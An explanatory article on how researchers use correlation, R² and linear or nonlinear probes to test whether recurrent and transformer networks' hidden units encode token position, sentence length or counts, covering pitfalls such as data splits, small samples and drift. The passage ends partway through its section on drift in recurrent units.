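# Correlation and probing as evidence that a neural network's hidden units encode a property

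## What it means to say that a network encodes a position or a count

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a translation, by computing many intermediate numbers. Researchers often find that some of these numbers vary with a quantity such as the position of the current word, the length of the sentence, or the number of brackets still open. They then report that the network "encodes" or "represents" that quantity. This claim can mean several things, and good evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for another.

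### Hidden units and the recurrent update

A hidden unit is one number in a network's internal state, which the network recomputes for each input. The unit's value on a given input is its activation. A network with 100 hidden units produces 100 activations for each input, which researchers treat as a vector.

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time. At time step t it combines the current item, xₜ, with the state left over from the step before:

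hₜ = R(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The function R stays the same at every step, and the starting state is usually all zeros. After the fifth word of a sentence, the state depends on all five words. Only the fifth enters the calculation directly, so any information about the first four must come from the previous state, hₜ₋₁.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a second set of numbers, the cell state, which changes at each step by this rule:

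cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × uₜ

Here fₜ is the forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old cell state remains. The candidate uₜ is a new value between −1 and 1. The input gate iₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the candidate the network adds. The network computes both gates and the candidate at every step from the current item and the previous hidden state. A third gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the new hidden state hₜ.

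Extreme settings of the gates turn a cell into a counter. When the forget and input gates are both 1, a candidate of 1 raises the cell's value by one and a candidate of −1 lowers it by one. A forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0 hold the value, and setting both gates to 0 resets it to 0. With both gates at 1, the cell counts the a's if the candidate is 1 for an "a" and 0 for any other symbol. If the candidate is 1 for every symbol, the cell counts time steps and so encodes position.

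LSTMs can learn this arrangement through ordinary training. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained a small LSTM to recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The trained network handled strings with up to 256 of each, and plots of its cell state showed a counting mechanism. It failed on longer strings because its gates never quite reached 0 or 1, so a cell might, for example, rise by 0.99 and fall by 0.98, accumulating an error.

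### Positions, lengths and counts

The target property is the quantity that researchers test activations against. Several target properties sound alike but differ. For example, suppose a network receives the sentence "The cat saw the unhappy dog" as tokens (words or pieces of words), with "unhappy" split into two tokens.

| | The | cat | saw | the | un | happy | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
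| Token position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Word position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Sentence length in words | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Words remaining | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running count of "the" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Token position and word position start to differ at "happy". Sentence length is constant within a sentence, so testing for it requires comparing different sentences. A network that processes a sentence from left to right can generally encode, at best, an estimate of the number of words remaining, because it has not yet received them. The count of "the" depends on which words occur as well as how many.

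Still, most of these rows rise or fall together. Over the seven tokens, the count of "the" has a correlation of 0.87 with token position, so a unit that tracked only position would appear to count "the" fairly well.

Brackets distinguish count from position more clearly, because the number of open brackets falls as brackets close. In the string ([{}]), an example from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), the number of open brackets runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 while position runs from 1 to 6. One network can carry both signals. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes an LSTM trained on six interleaved kinds of bracket, in which six of the eight units behaved as separate counters, each following the depth of one kind. In some of the study's networks, certain units tracked the length of the input instead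 of depth.

### Correlation, R² and probes

The figure of 0.87 is a Pearson correlation. It lies between −1 and 1, and it approaches either end as the paired values approach a straight line. A related measure, R², starts from a prediction of the target property. It compares the prediction's squared errors with the squared errors of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction) / (squared errors of guessing the average)

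R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. When the prediction is a straight line fitted to the same points, R² is the square of the correlation. So token position accounts for 75% of the variance in the count of "the" in the sample sentence.

That figure overstates how well the line predicts, because the line was fitted to those same seven points. Researchers therefore score predictions on held-out data, examples not used in the fitting, where R² can fall below zero. Sharma and colleagues found an extreme case in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which has no recurrent state and connects the tokens of a sequence through a mechanism called attention. They used a small transformer's activations to predict how many distracting nouns stood between a subject and its verb. On sentences unlike those used for fitting,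 R² was −12.3, so the squared errors were about thirteen times those of a constant guess. For bracket depth, the correlation stayed positive on unfamiliar data while R² went negative, because the predictions were in roughly the right order but had the wrong values.

A single unit may carry only part of a signal, so researchers usually combine many units. A probe is a small model trained to predict the target property from the network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant.

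In a clear example, *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) trained an LSTM with 100 hidden units to recall the middle item of a sequence of 300, then fitted a linear regression to predict the number of items seen so far from the network's activations. This method was first used on a translation network with units that tracked length. On test data, the regression on the whole cell state had an R² of 0.998.

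Other probes sort inputs into classes. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues compressed each sentence into one vector and trained a probe to predict which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into. They used 150,000 sentences for training and 25,000 for testing. With LSTM vectors of enough dimensions, the probe was right between 82% and 87% of the time, compared with 20.1% for always choosing the most common range.

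*Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes an "encoding probe" that predicts the activations from the property, as neuroscientists already do with brain recordings. Below, "probe" means the more usual kind, which predicts the property from the activations.

### What early probing papers concluded

Early papers interpreted probing scores rather freely, and Belinkov (2021) collected their wording in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, took a classifier's success to show that a network was "storing readable tense information". Adi and colleagues, who included Belinkov, assumed that a property no classifier can predict "is not encoded in the representation", then softened this in brackets to "not encoded in a useful way". Some work went further and took a good score as a sign of how the network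 performs its own task. Belinkov observed that this literature often used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely.

The main correction in Belinkov's survey concerns the separation between the network and the probe. Researchers first train the network on its own task, then train the probe on the resulting activations. The probe's score measures the relation between the activations and the property. It does not take the network's predictions into account, so it cannot show whether those predictions depend on the property. Belinkov concluded that probing supports relative claims about how extractable a property is from one representation compared with another, and that claims about whether the network uses the property require changing the activations.

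Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still hold that position in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They accept a probe as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses for causal tests, but not as evidence that the model uses the information. They also reject the old inference that information is absent if a probe fails to find it, since the probe may have been too simple.

### Decodable, learned, used

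The corrected wording leaves three separate claims where "encodes" had blurred them into one.

A property is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the activations. The evidence is the probe's score on held-out data, compared with that of a trivial guess. Decodability depends on the kind of probe, so a property may be decodable by a nonlinear probe but not by a linear one. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) makes this explicit by defining decodability in terms of a representation, a family of permitted readouts, and a tolerance for error. The paper uses "encoding" for a weaker condition that involves no readout, which is that the activations and the property share at least some minimum amount of information.

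A property is *learned* if training put it into the activations. A high score on a trained network cannot establish this alone, because the architecture may supply the signal before training begins. One check is to compare the trained network with the same architecture with random weights. Conneau and colleagues did this for sentence length, in six classes, using an LSTM that processes each sentence in both directions and keeps each unit's largest value. A probe predicted length from the network's vectors with 73.3% accuracy when the weights were random, 71.7% after training to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, and 66.0% after training to predict the next sentence. On this evidence, neither kind of training made length easier to decode. Training the same architecture to reproduce its input raised the accuracy to 99.1%, which suggests that this training did put length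 information into the activations.

A network *uses* a property if the network's output depends on it. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, in which researchers change activations and observe the effect on the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* treats use as a fact about the function that produces the output, and proves that decodability does not imply use, because a readout can recover a property even when changing its value never changes the output.

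A probe can also recover a property from a trained network that does not use it. Sharma and colleagues found that a probe's predictions of bracket depth correlated with true depth at about 0.67 in transformers trained on their harder bracket tasks, yet deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce those networks' accuracy. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) recovered linguistic properties from models that could not have used them for their task.

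The layers where a probe reads a count most accurately may not be the layers where changing the activations affects the network's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count objects in an image. In its final layers, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' locations with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same locations, but replacing the activations there could change the answer.

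### Why decodability alone is weak

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the objection that "correlations are cheap". This objection can be stated exactly for probes. Position, length and counts are all functions of the input, so anyone who has the sentence can work them out. If no two sentences produce the same network state, anyone who has the state can in principle recover the sentence and work out these properties too.

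Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be the sentence, R the vectors that the network computes from it, and T the target property. Processing data can lose information about T and can never add any, so R holds at most as much as S. But if every sentence has its own R, one can process R back into S, so S holds at most as much as R:

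I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The two amounts are therefore equal. The authors argue that the result from a perfect probe describes the language, not the representation.

In 2020 the premise that every sentence has its own state was a mild assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved it for the usual kind of transformer language model. The activations vary so smoothly with the network's weights that two given inputs can share a final state only for a vanishingly small set of weight settings. Random initialisation lands in that set with probability zero, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not move the weights into it. The paper also reports a comparison of about five billion pairs of inputs, none of which shared a state. The theorem holds before training as well as after, so position and length can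 in principle be recovered from the states of an untrained transformer.

The theorem does not extend to recurrent networks. Weiss and colleagues point out that a simple recurrent network with finite precision has only finitely many states, so some long inputs must share a state. However, a probe for length needs far less information than the whole input contains.

Adi and colleagues showed that a probe can predict sentence length even from a representation built without a counter. They replaced the LSTM with a plain average of word vectors, which discards word order, and a probe still predicted sentence length with 45% to 65% accuracy. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the choice of words was not the main cause. Their explanation is that if the entries of word vectors scatter around zero, they cancel more completely as the average takes in more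 words, and the averaged vector shrinks. For independent entries, the vector's typical length is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of words, so a sentence with four times as many words gives a vector about half as long.

A probe can still measure how easy the property is to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for whole inputs: a transformer's states determine the text uniquely, but computing it is difficult. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information easier to extract, though they knew of hardly any attempt to define that ease rigorously. Researchers usually restrict the probe instead. An R² of 0.998 from a linear regression shows that a weighted sum of cell values is enough to recover the time step. This is a much stronger result than showing that the information is present. The regression doesn't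 show whether training arranged the cell values that way or the recurrent update would have produced such a sum anyway.

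## Measuring how well units track a position or count

Researchers first identified units that track position by looking at plots. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text by the value of a single cell. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and decayed slowly until the next newline. Other cells turned on inside quotation marks, or rose with the indentation of a block of code.

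The cell returns to a high value at every newline, which a cell that merely changed with time would not do. But Karpathy and colleagues gave no score for this cell, so a reader cannot tell how closely it followed the position in the line or how often it went wrong.

*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* also relied on plots, which showed each cell's value alongside the depth of one kind of bracket. This works for eight units, but nobody can inspect a thousand units over many sentences. The network may also spread a count over several units, none of which looks like a counter. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) raised both objections in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, and proposed fitting a linear probe, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to the network's whole state at every step.

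### From recordings to scores

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network, with its weights fixed, on sequences that it did not see in training.
2. At every time step, record the activations and the true value of the target property.
3. For each unit, fit a straight line that predicts the target from that unit's activation, compute R², and rank the units by it.
4. Fit a regression on groups of units, and another on the whole layer.

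A unit that falls by 1 at every step scores as high as one that rises by 1, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. Comparing the single-unit scores with the whole-layer score shows whether the signal is concentrated in a few units or spread across many.

In an LSTM, researchers also have to choose whether to record the cell state or the hidden state. The network computes the hidden state by passing the cell state through tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, and then applying a gate. If a cell counts in steps of 1, tanh turns counts of 7 and 8 into 0.9999983 and 0.9999998, and a linear regression on the hidden state can hardly separate them. The two studies of counting described below both used cell values.

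The target can be any quantity that a hypothesis predicts at each step. Hupkes and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM with no separate cell state, on spelled-out arithmetic such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))". After the word "three", a network that keeps a running total of the whole expression should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, whereas one that works out the current bracket separately should hold 2 − 3 = −1. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, one probe's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total, and another's correlated at 0.52 with the bracket values.

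Both probes used the same states, so comparing their scores supports the running total over the alternative, which a single high score could not do. Plotted step by step, the predicted total changed smoothly at every step, while the true total often stays constant for several steps and then jumps. The network therefore seemed to track the running total only approximately.

### Length in a translation network

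Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) applied this procedure to machine translation in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*. Older statistical systems tended to produce translations that were too short, so their builders had to add explicit corrections for length. Neural systems produced translations of about the right length without this correction, and Shi and colleagues wanted to know how. Their systems used an encoder LSTM to turn the source sentence into a state and a decoder LSTM to produce the translation from that state.

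They began with a network small enough to inspect completely. It had four hidden units and learned to copy strings of a's and b's from 2,500 random examples of up to nine letters. The researchers plotted the four cell values after the encoder had processed each string:

- Unit1 followed the length of the string. A string of seven letters might give it a value of −6.99.
- Unit2 followed the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ended in "a".
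- Unit3 followed the number of a's at the start of the string, and stayed below 1 if the string started with "b".
- Unit4 had a less clear role. For most strings, its value varied with both the length and the excess of b's.

Unit1's value fell by about 1 for each letter the encoder processed, then rose with each letter the decoder produced. When it reached zero, the probability of the marker that ends the output rose sharply.

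This account also fits the network's mistakes. On new strings of up to 14 letters, the network sometimes confused an "a" with a "b", but the output always had the right length. On much longer strings the length could be slightly wrong. When given 28 b's, for example, the network produced 27. Shi and colleagues explained that unit1 does not change by exactly 1 at each step, so small errors add up. Small errors also added up in the counters that Weiss and colleagues studied. The agreement between unit1 and the output length suggests that the decoder uses this unit, but Shi and colleagues did not change unit1's value to test whether the output length would also change.

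They then trained a full translation system with two layers of 1,000 LSTM units on about 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. They passed English test sentences through the trained encoder and, after each token, recorded the cell values and the length of the string so far, which is the token's position.

The recordings contained 143,379 token observations. A least-squares regression on all 1,000 cell values gave an R² of 0.990 in the first layer, the one closer to the source text, and 0.981 in the second. No single unit matched the copying network's unit1. The best unit in the second layer, unit109, had an R² of 0.894.

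On a sample sentence, unit109 and another high-scoring unit, unit334, behaved similarly in both the encoder and the decoder. The probability of ending the translation rose much more sharply than either unit's value, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 0.998. Shi and colleagues therefore described the two units as features that "contribute quantitatively" to the decision to stop, rather than as a switch. They still concluded that a collection of units "learns to explicitly implement" length control. The regression supports the narrower conclusion that token position is linearly decodable from the encoder's cell state.

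### Ranking units and choosing groups

A ranking of single units doesn't tell a researcher which units work best together. Shi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing ten units:

| Units in the regression | R², first layer | R², second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with the highest individual R² | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| Ten from greedy search | 0.968 | 0.957 |
| Ten from beam search | 0.969 | 0.958 |
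| All 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.981 |

Greedy search starts with the best single unit and repeatedly adds the unit that raises the group's R² the most. In the first layer, it did far better than taking the ten units with the highest individual scores, probably because those units were redundant. If ten units rise and fall together, the last nine add little to the first, while a unit with a modest individual score may correct the errors of the others.

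Beam search keeps several promising groups at each size and extends all of them, so the best group of seven may not contain the best group of six. In the second layer, for example, the best six units included unit928, but the best seven had two other units in its place. Greedy search never removes a unit, so it cannot make such a replacement. Beam search's advantage over greedy search was only 0.001 in each layer.

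Most of the position signal in the second layer is available from a few units. One unit reached an R² of 0.894, two reached 0.936, and seven reached 0.955. Adding the other 993 units raised R² to 0.981.

Neither search guarantees the best group. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten units out of 1,000, and finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used an optimisation method that can prove a small group of units optimal. They first kept only the units whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property, so the proof covers only those units. For larger groups, they fitted a probe, kept the units with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer and fewer units. They worked mainly with yes-or-no properties but noted that all these methods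 extend to continuous targets, such as a count.

A group of units can also score well even when the ranking that selected them is poor. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the ranking from the probe by giving each of two probes the units that another method had ranked highest. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of them, one probe did better with randomly chosen or deliberately bad units than the other did with its own top-ranked units. In those cases, the choice of probe affected the score more than the quality of the ranking did. Researchers comparing two rankings should therefore score both with the same probe, and preferably repeat the comparison with other probes.

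Researchers sometimes skip the search and rank units by their weights in the whole-layer regression. These weights are hard to interpret when units are correlated. If two units carry the same signal, many pairs of weights give almost the same prediction, and a unit that tracks position well may get a weight near zero. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) warned of this problem in their own regression in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, and tested the units with large weights separately by switching them off.

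An L1 penalty adds a term to the regression's loss that grows with the total absolute size of the weights. This sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving a small group of units. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, used L1-penalized regression to predict from a few LSTM components whether a word lay inside a phrase. If two units are nearly identical, which one gets a nonzero weight may be arbitrary, so a zero weight does not show that a unit lacks the signal.

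### Counting time steps in a recall task

*LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* applied the method of Shi and colleagues to an LSTM that recalls the middle item of a 300-item sequence. The whole cell state gave an R² of 0.998, while the best single units, 77 and 61, gave 0.919 and 0.901.

The researchers had reasoned that the network could solve the task by counting up to the middle item, storing it, and holding it until the end. They plotted the activations of the two units for a randomly chosen sequence that the network had recalled correctly. Both activations rose in a straight line until the item to be remembered, then fell to nearly zero. The timing of the fall supports the hypothesis, because a value that only drifted with time would not be expected to fall sharply at that step.

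The same plot makes the single-unit scores hard to interpret. Suppose a unit rises steadily over the first half of the 300-step sequence and stays at zero over the second half. Over the full sequence, its R² with the time step is only about 0.20, and the correlation is negative because the unit's high values all come before the middle. A score of 0.919 must therefore cover a narrower range of steps, or the plotted sequence must be unusual. The paper does not specify which steps the scores cover, and without that range, the score of a unit that resets or collapses is hard to interpret.

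The two counting studies ran different checks:

| Check | Shi and colleagues | *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded the network on test sequences | Yes | Yes |
| Scored the regression on held-out data | Not reported | Yes |
| Compared with an untrained network | No | No |
| Ran a control task for the probe | No | No |
| Changed the units and observed the output | No | No |

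Shi and colleagues report no held-out score, but this probably matters little. A regression on p units unrelated to the target has an expected R² of about p/n on the n observations used to fit it. With 1,000 units and 143,379 observations, this is about 0.007.

Observations from the same sentence resemble one another, so the effective number of observations is smaller than the actual number. If the test sentences average 25 tokens, as the training sentences did, the test data contains about 5,700 sentences. Even if each sentence counted as one observation, chance would produce an R² of about 0.18, far below 0.981.

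Both studies lack an untrained baseline, which is a more serious problem. Held-out data protects against fitting noise, but a signal that recurrence produces without any training would appear in the held-out sequences too.

### Splitting the data by sequence

A held-out score is reliable only if the training and test sets are well separated. If researchers split the tokens at random, most sentences will have tokens in both sets. The hidden state changes gradually from one token to the next, so for a test token at position 12, the training set will often contain similar states from positions 11 and 13 of the same sentence. A flexible probe can then score well by recognising the sentence.

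The problem is worst for sentence length, which is the same at every token of a sentence. A probe that has learned the state's typical pattern for one sentence can give the right length even if the state has no general signal for length. Splitting the data by sequence removes this shortcut because all tokens of a sentence go into the same set, either training or test.

Regression can mislead in brain research, where researchers use it to predict brain activity from a language model's activations. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined brain scans of people reading passages of three or four sentences. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training and test sets. Feghhi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content, which recorded only which passage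 a sentence belonged to and how close sentences were within it. Under the shuffled split, these features predicted brain activity better than activations from the language model GPT2-XL did.

The split also reversed the ranking of the model's layers. The early and late layers scored best with shuffled data, but the middle layers scored best when each passage stayed in one set. Across layers, the scores under the two splits had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. *LITcoder* (2025) found the same inflation in recordings of people following stories. Keeping blocks of time together reduced it, and trimming the blocks' edges reduced it further.

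Current studies of networks often split training and test data by input. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how language models retrieve items from a list, took 20 examples from each prompt and used 1,000 prompts for training and a separate 1,000 for testing. The researchers redrew both sets and refitted the probe eight times, which shows how much the score depends on the particular prompts.

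Researchers also need to score the best unit on different sequences from the ones they used to choose it. The highest of 1,000 scores is partly luck, because the top unit is likely to be one whose noise happened to match the target, and that luck does not carry over to new sequences. The same applies to choosing a group of units, a layer, or any setting of the probe. Luck inflates R² only slightly when samples are very large, but the effect grows quickly as the number of sequences shrinks. Researchers who test each unit for significance must also correct for the number of units they tested.

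When data is scarce, nested cross-validation lets researchers use every observation both to choose a probe's settings and to test it. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five parts, hold out each part in turn for testing, and split the other four further to choose the settings. Lakretz and colleagues used this procedure to predict syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word, from the activations of an LSTM language model, and obtained a test R² of 0.85. Because depth tends to rise with a word's position in the sentence, they selected words for which it did not.

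### Sample size and penalties

Lakretz and colleagues had 4,033 observations and a network with 1,300 units. By the p/n rule, 1,300 units of pure noise would reach an R² of about 0.32 on the data used for fitting. They reduced this risk with ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

(squared errors of the prediction) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 0, the method is ordinary least squares. A larger λ shrinks the weights, so the regression relies less on coincidences in the sample but may also fit a real signal less closely. Researchers choose λ by testing different values on data they don't use to fit the weights or compute the final score.

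Large models make the problem harder, because one layer may have thousands of units. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) fitted ordinary least squares to 4,096 dimensions with only 4,500 training samples. Fitting pure noise this way would give an R² of about 0.91 on those samples. The study avoided this inflation by scoring its probes on 500 held-out samples, but without a penalty on the weights, a real signal can then look weak or absent. If the activations behaved like independent random variables, fitting so many weights to so few samples would make the squared error on new data about 11 times the noise variance.

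A unit whose values vary only slightly needs a large weight to affect the prediction, but the ridge penalty discourages large weights. Researchers therefore usually rescale every unit to the same variance before fitting, as *Shifting Mechanisms* did.

The number of sequences needed depends on the study. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many samples would distinguish two probing set-ups. For position and counts, the number of sequences matters more than the number of tokens, because tokens from the same sequence are far from independent.

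### Choosing the scale of the answer

R² depends on the range of the target as well as the size of the errors. If every sentence in the translation task has 25 tokens, an R² of 0.990 corresponds to a typical error of 0.7 tokens, and unit109's R² of 0.894 corresponds to 2.3 tokens. In the recall task, an R² of 0.998 over 300 time steps corresponds to a typical error of nearly 4 steps, which is larger than either translation error despite the higher R². The recall network has to identify one exact step, and it recalls the middle item perfectly, so its state must mark that step more precisely than the overall regression does.

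Researchers often report a probe's error on the same scale as the position or count it predicts. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) fitted linear probes for a count in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. For prompts that repeated one token, R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any processing. In the middle and later layers, the average error was 0.09 to 0.25 for these prompts and 0.29 to 0.52 for prompts whose tokens all differed.

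A count is a whole number, so researchers can also round the prediction and check whether it is exactly right. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) did this with a transformer that processes strings of symbols. Its probes used 256 activations from one position to predict how many times a given symbol had occurred so far. After rounding, the predictions were right at least 99.2% of the time. A probe on the embeddings alone was right 9.6% of the time for one of these counts, and a probe fitted to shuffled counts was right 10.2% of the time. Both had an R² just below zero.

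The researchers fitted a separate probe at each of positions 32, 64 and 100. Position was constant within each probe's data, so it could not account for the probe's success. The researchers acknowledge that the result does not show that one readout works at all positions. This limits the claim, because a counter with the same step size throughout the sequence would allow a single readout.

A probe can treat each position as a separate class instead of predicting a number. *Shifting Mechanisms* trained a classifier with 20 classes, one for each place in a list, so guessing gives 5% accuracy. A linear classifier learns separate weights for each position, while a linear regression fits all positions with one set of weights. The classifier can therefore use a unit that is active only at position 7, or one whose activation rises and then falls along the list.

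A classifier needs enough examples of every position, but late positions are rare because few sentences are long. Ordinary accuracy treats a guess of 8 for position 7 as no better than a guess of 20. A classifier also cannot predict positions outside its training range, whereas a regression trained on short sequences can be tested on longer ones, where it should still work if the units really count.

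Researchers also have to choose which constant guess to use as the baseline. For a regression on held-out data, Feghhi and colleagues used the average of the training data, which can be computed without seeing the held-out data. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which fits linear probes to the remaining length of a language model's output, uses the median.

### Position signals that a straight line misses

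All the single-unit scores so far measure how closely activation and position follow a straight line. A unit can depend completely on position and still score zero. For example, if a unit is active only in the middle of the sequence, its low values at the start and the end cancel out.

Some units in trained language models track position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the OPT family of transformers, whose units are either active or exactly zero. They measured the mutual information between whether a unit was active and the token's position. Some units were active only within certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten such units had similar patterns of ranges, shifted relative to one another, that together covered all 2,048 positions.

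Ranking units by their individual R² can miss a position code that is spread across many units. Suppose each of ten units is active over a different tenth of the sequence. The two units at the ends have the highest individual R², 0.27, and those near the middle score almost zero. But a regression on all ten can predict the average position in each unit's range, so its predictions rise in ten steps and reach an R² of 0.99. A regression on the whole layer is therefore still worth running when single units score low.

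Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, used a single-unit measure that does not assume a straight line. They calculated how much of a unit's variance disappears once its position is known:

1 − (average variance of the unit among tokens at the same position) / (total variance of the unit)

The share of a unit's variance that position accounts for is 1 if the unit always takes the same value at a given position, however that value changes from one position to the next. In an English-to-Spanish LSTM with 500 units in each layer, position accounted for 92% of the variance of one unit and 88% of another. Bau and colleagues found these units with a ranking that did not use position. It ordered units by how strongly each one correlated with some unit in every other network they had trained. Position accounted for more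 than 60% of the variance in eight of the top ten units.

The formula measures how well the position predicts the unit's value, but the value may predict the position much less well. A unit that takes one value at odd positions and another at even positions would score 1, even though its value could not distinguish position 3 from position 21.

A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can detect curves and combinations of units that a weighted sum misses. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear model because they wanted the probe to read out information, not perform complex computations of its own. The more flexible the probe, the less a high score reveals about how the network arranges the information. A low score from a flexible probe seems to be better evidence that the information is absent than a low score from a linear one, but the information may still be present.

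In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. Networks with 48 and 64 units repeated 95% and 97% of the test sequences without error, so the final state must contain nearly all the information about which token stood where. Yet a linear probe on that state was only 1% accurate for both sizes, and a small neural network used as a probe reached only 2% and 4%.

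These GRUs encode a symbol's position by magnitude. Each symbol has its own direction in activation space, the same at every position, and the network adds it to the state at a scale that depends on the position. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model in which each token's scale is 0.4 times that of the one before (1, 0.4, 0.16, and so on). The scales of all later tokens add up to less than 0.67, so the first token dominates the sum. The network outputs this token, receives it back as input, and subtracts it from the state. The second token is now the largest, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues called these "onion representations" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

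A probe that predicts all the tokens at once cannot peel them off one by one. When Csordás and colleagues built a probe that subtracts each token after identifying it, accuracy rose to 92% for networks with 48 units and 97% for those with 64. The small size of the state does not by itself explain the earlier failure, because 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as input, and so could not peel, learned a different arrangement that a linear probe decoded with 89% accuracy.

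An intervention confirmed that the networks use the layers. The researchers changed one stored token by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' directions, scaled for the position. The networks with 48 and 64 units then produced the altered sequence 83% and 87% of the time, respectively. Interventions that assumed a separate set of directions for each position almost never worked on these networks.

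The finding is limited because the arrangement suits a task that retrieves items in a fixed order, and only the smallest networks depended on it. GRUs with 512 or more units represented each position in its own directions, and linear probes were at least 97% accurate. The probes also had to identify the token at each position, which is harder than decoding the number of steps so far.

The small GRUs could repeat the sequence almost perfectly, but a researcher who had tried only the two standard probes on them would have concluded that they did not store it. A low linear score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a property, because it shows only that one family of readouts failed on one set of data. If the network's behaviour requires the property, the network more likely stores it in another form.

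## Why recurrent networks show position signals without counting

A low probing score can miss a property that a network stores, as the small GRUs showed, and a high score for position can wrongly suggest that a network counts. A recurrent network adds new input to an old state at every step. If those inputs do not average to zero, the average value of a unit moves steadily as the sequence goes on, which is called drift. A regression can predict position from drift, even on held-out sequences, when training never produced a counter.

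### A unit that adds up its inputs

Consider one hidden unit that keeps a fraction a of its old value and adds a new input at each step, starting from zero:

hₜ = a × hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

In an LSTM's cell state, a corresponds to the forget gate and xₜ to the candidate multiplied by the input gate. Suppose that the inputs are independent random numbers with mean m and standard deviation s. They have the same distribution at every step, so no single input contains any information about position. The first three values of the unit are

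h₁ = x₁

h₂ = a × x₁ + x₂

h₃ = a² × x₁ + a × x₂ + x₃

Each input contributes m on average, shrunk by a for every step since it arrived. Adding up these contributions gives the unit's average value at step t:

average of hₜ = m(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹) = m(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a)

So the average depends on t unless m is zero. In a real network, m would be exactly zero only by coincidence, because common words push a unit more often than rare ones do, and most networks also add a constant bias at every step.

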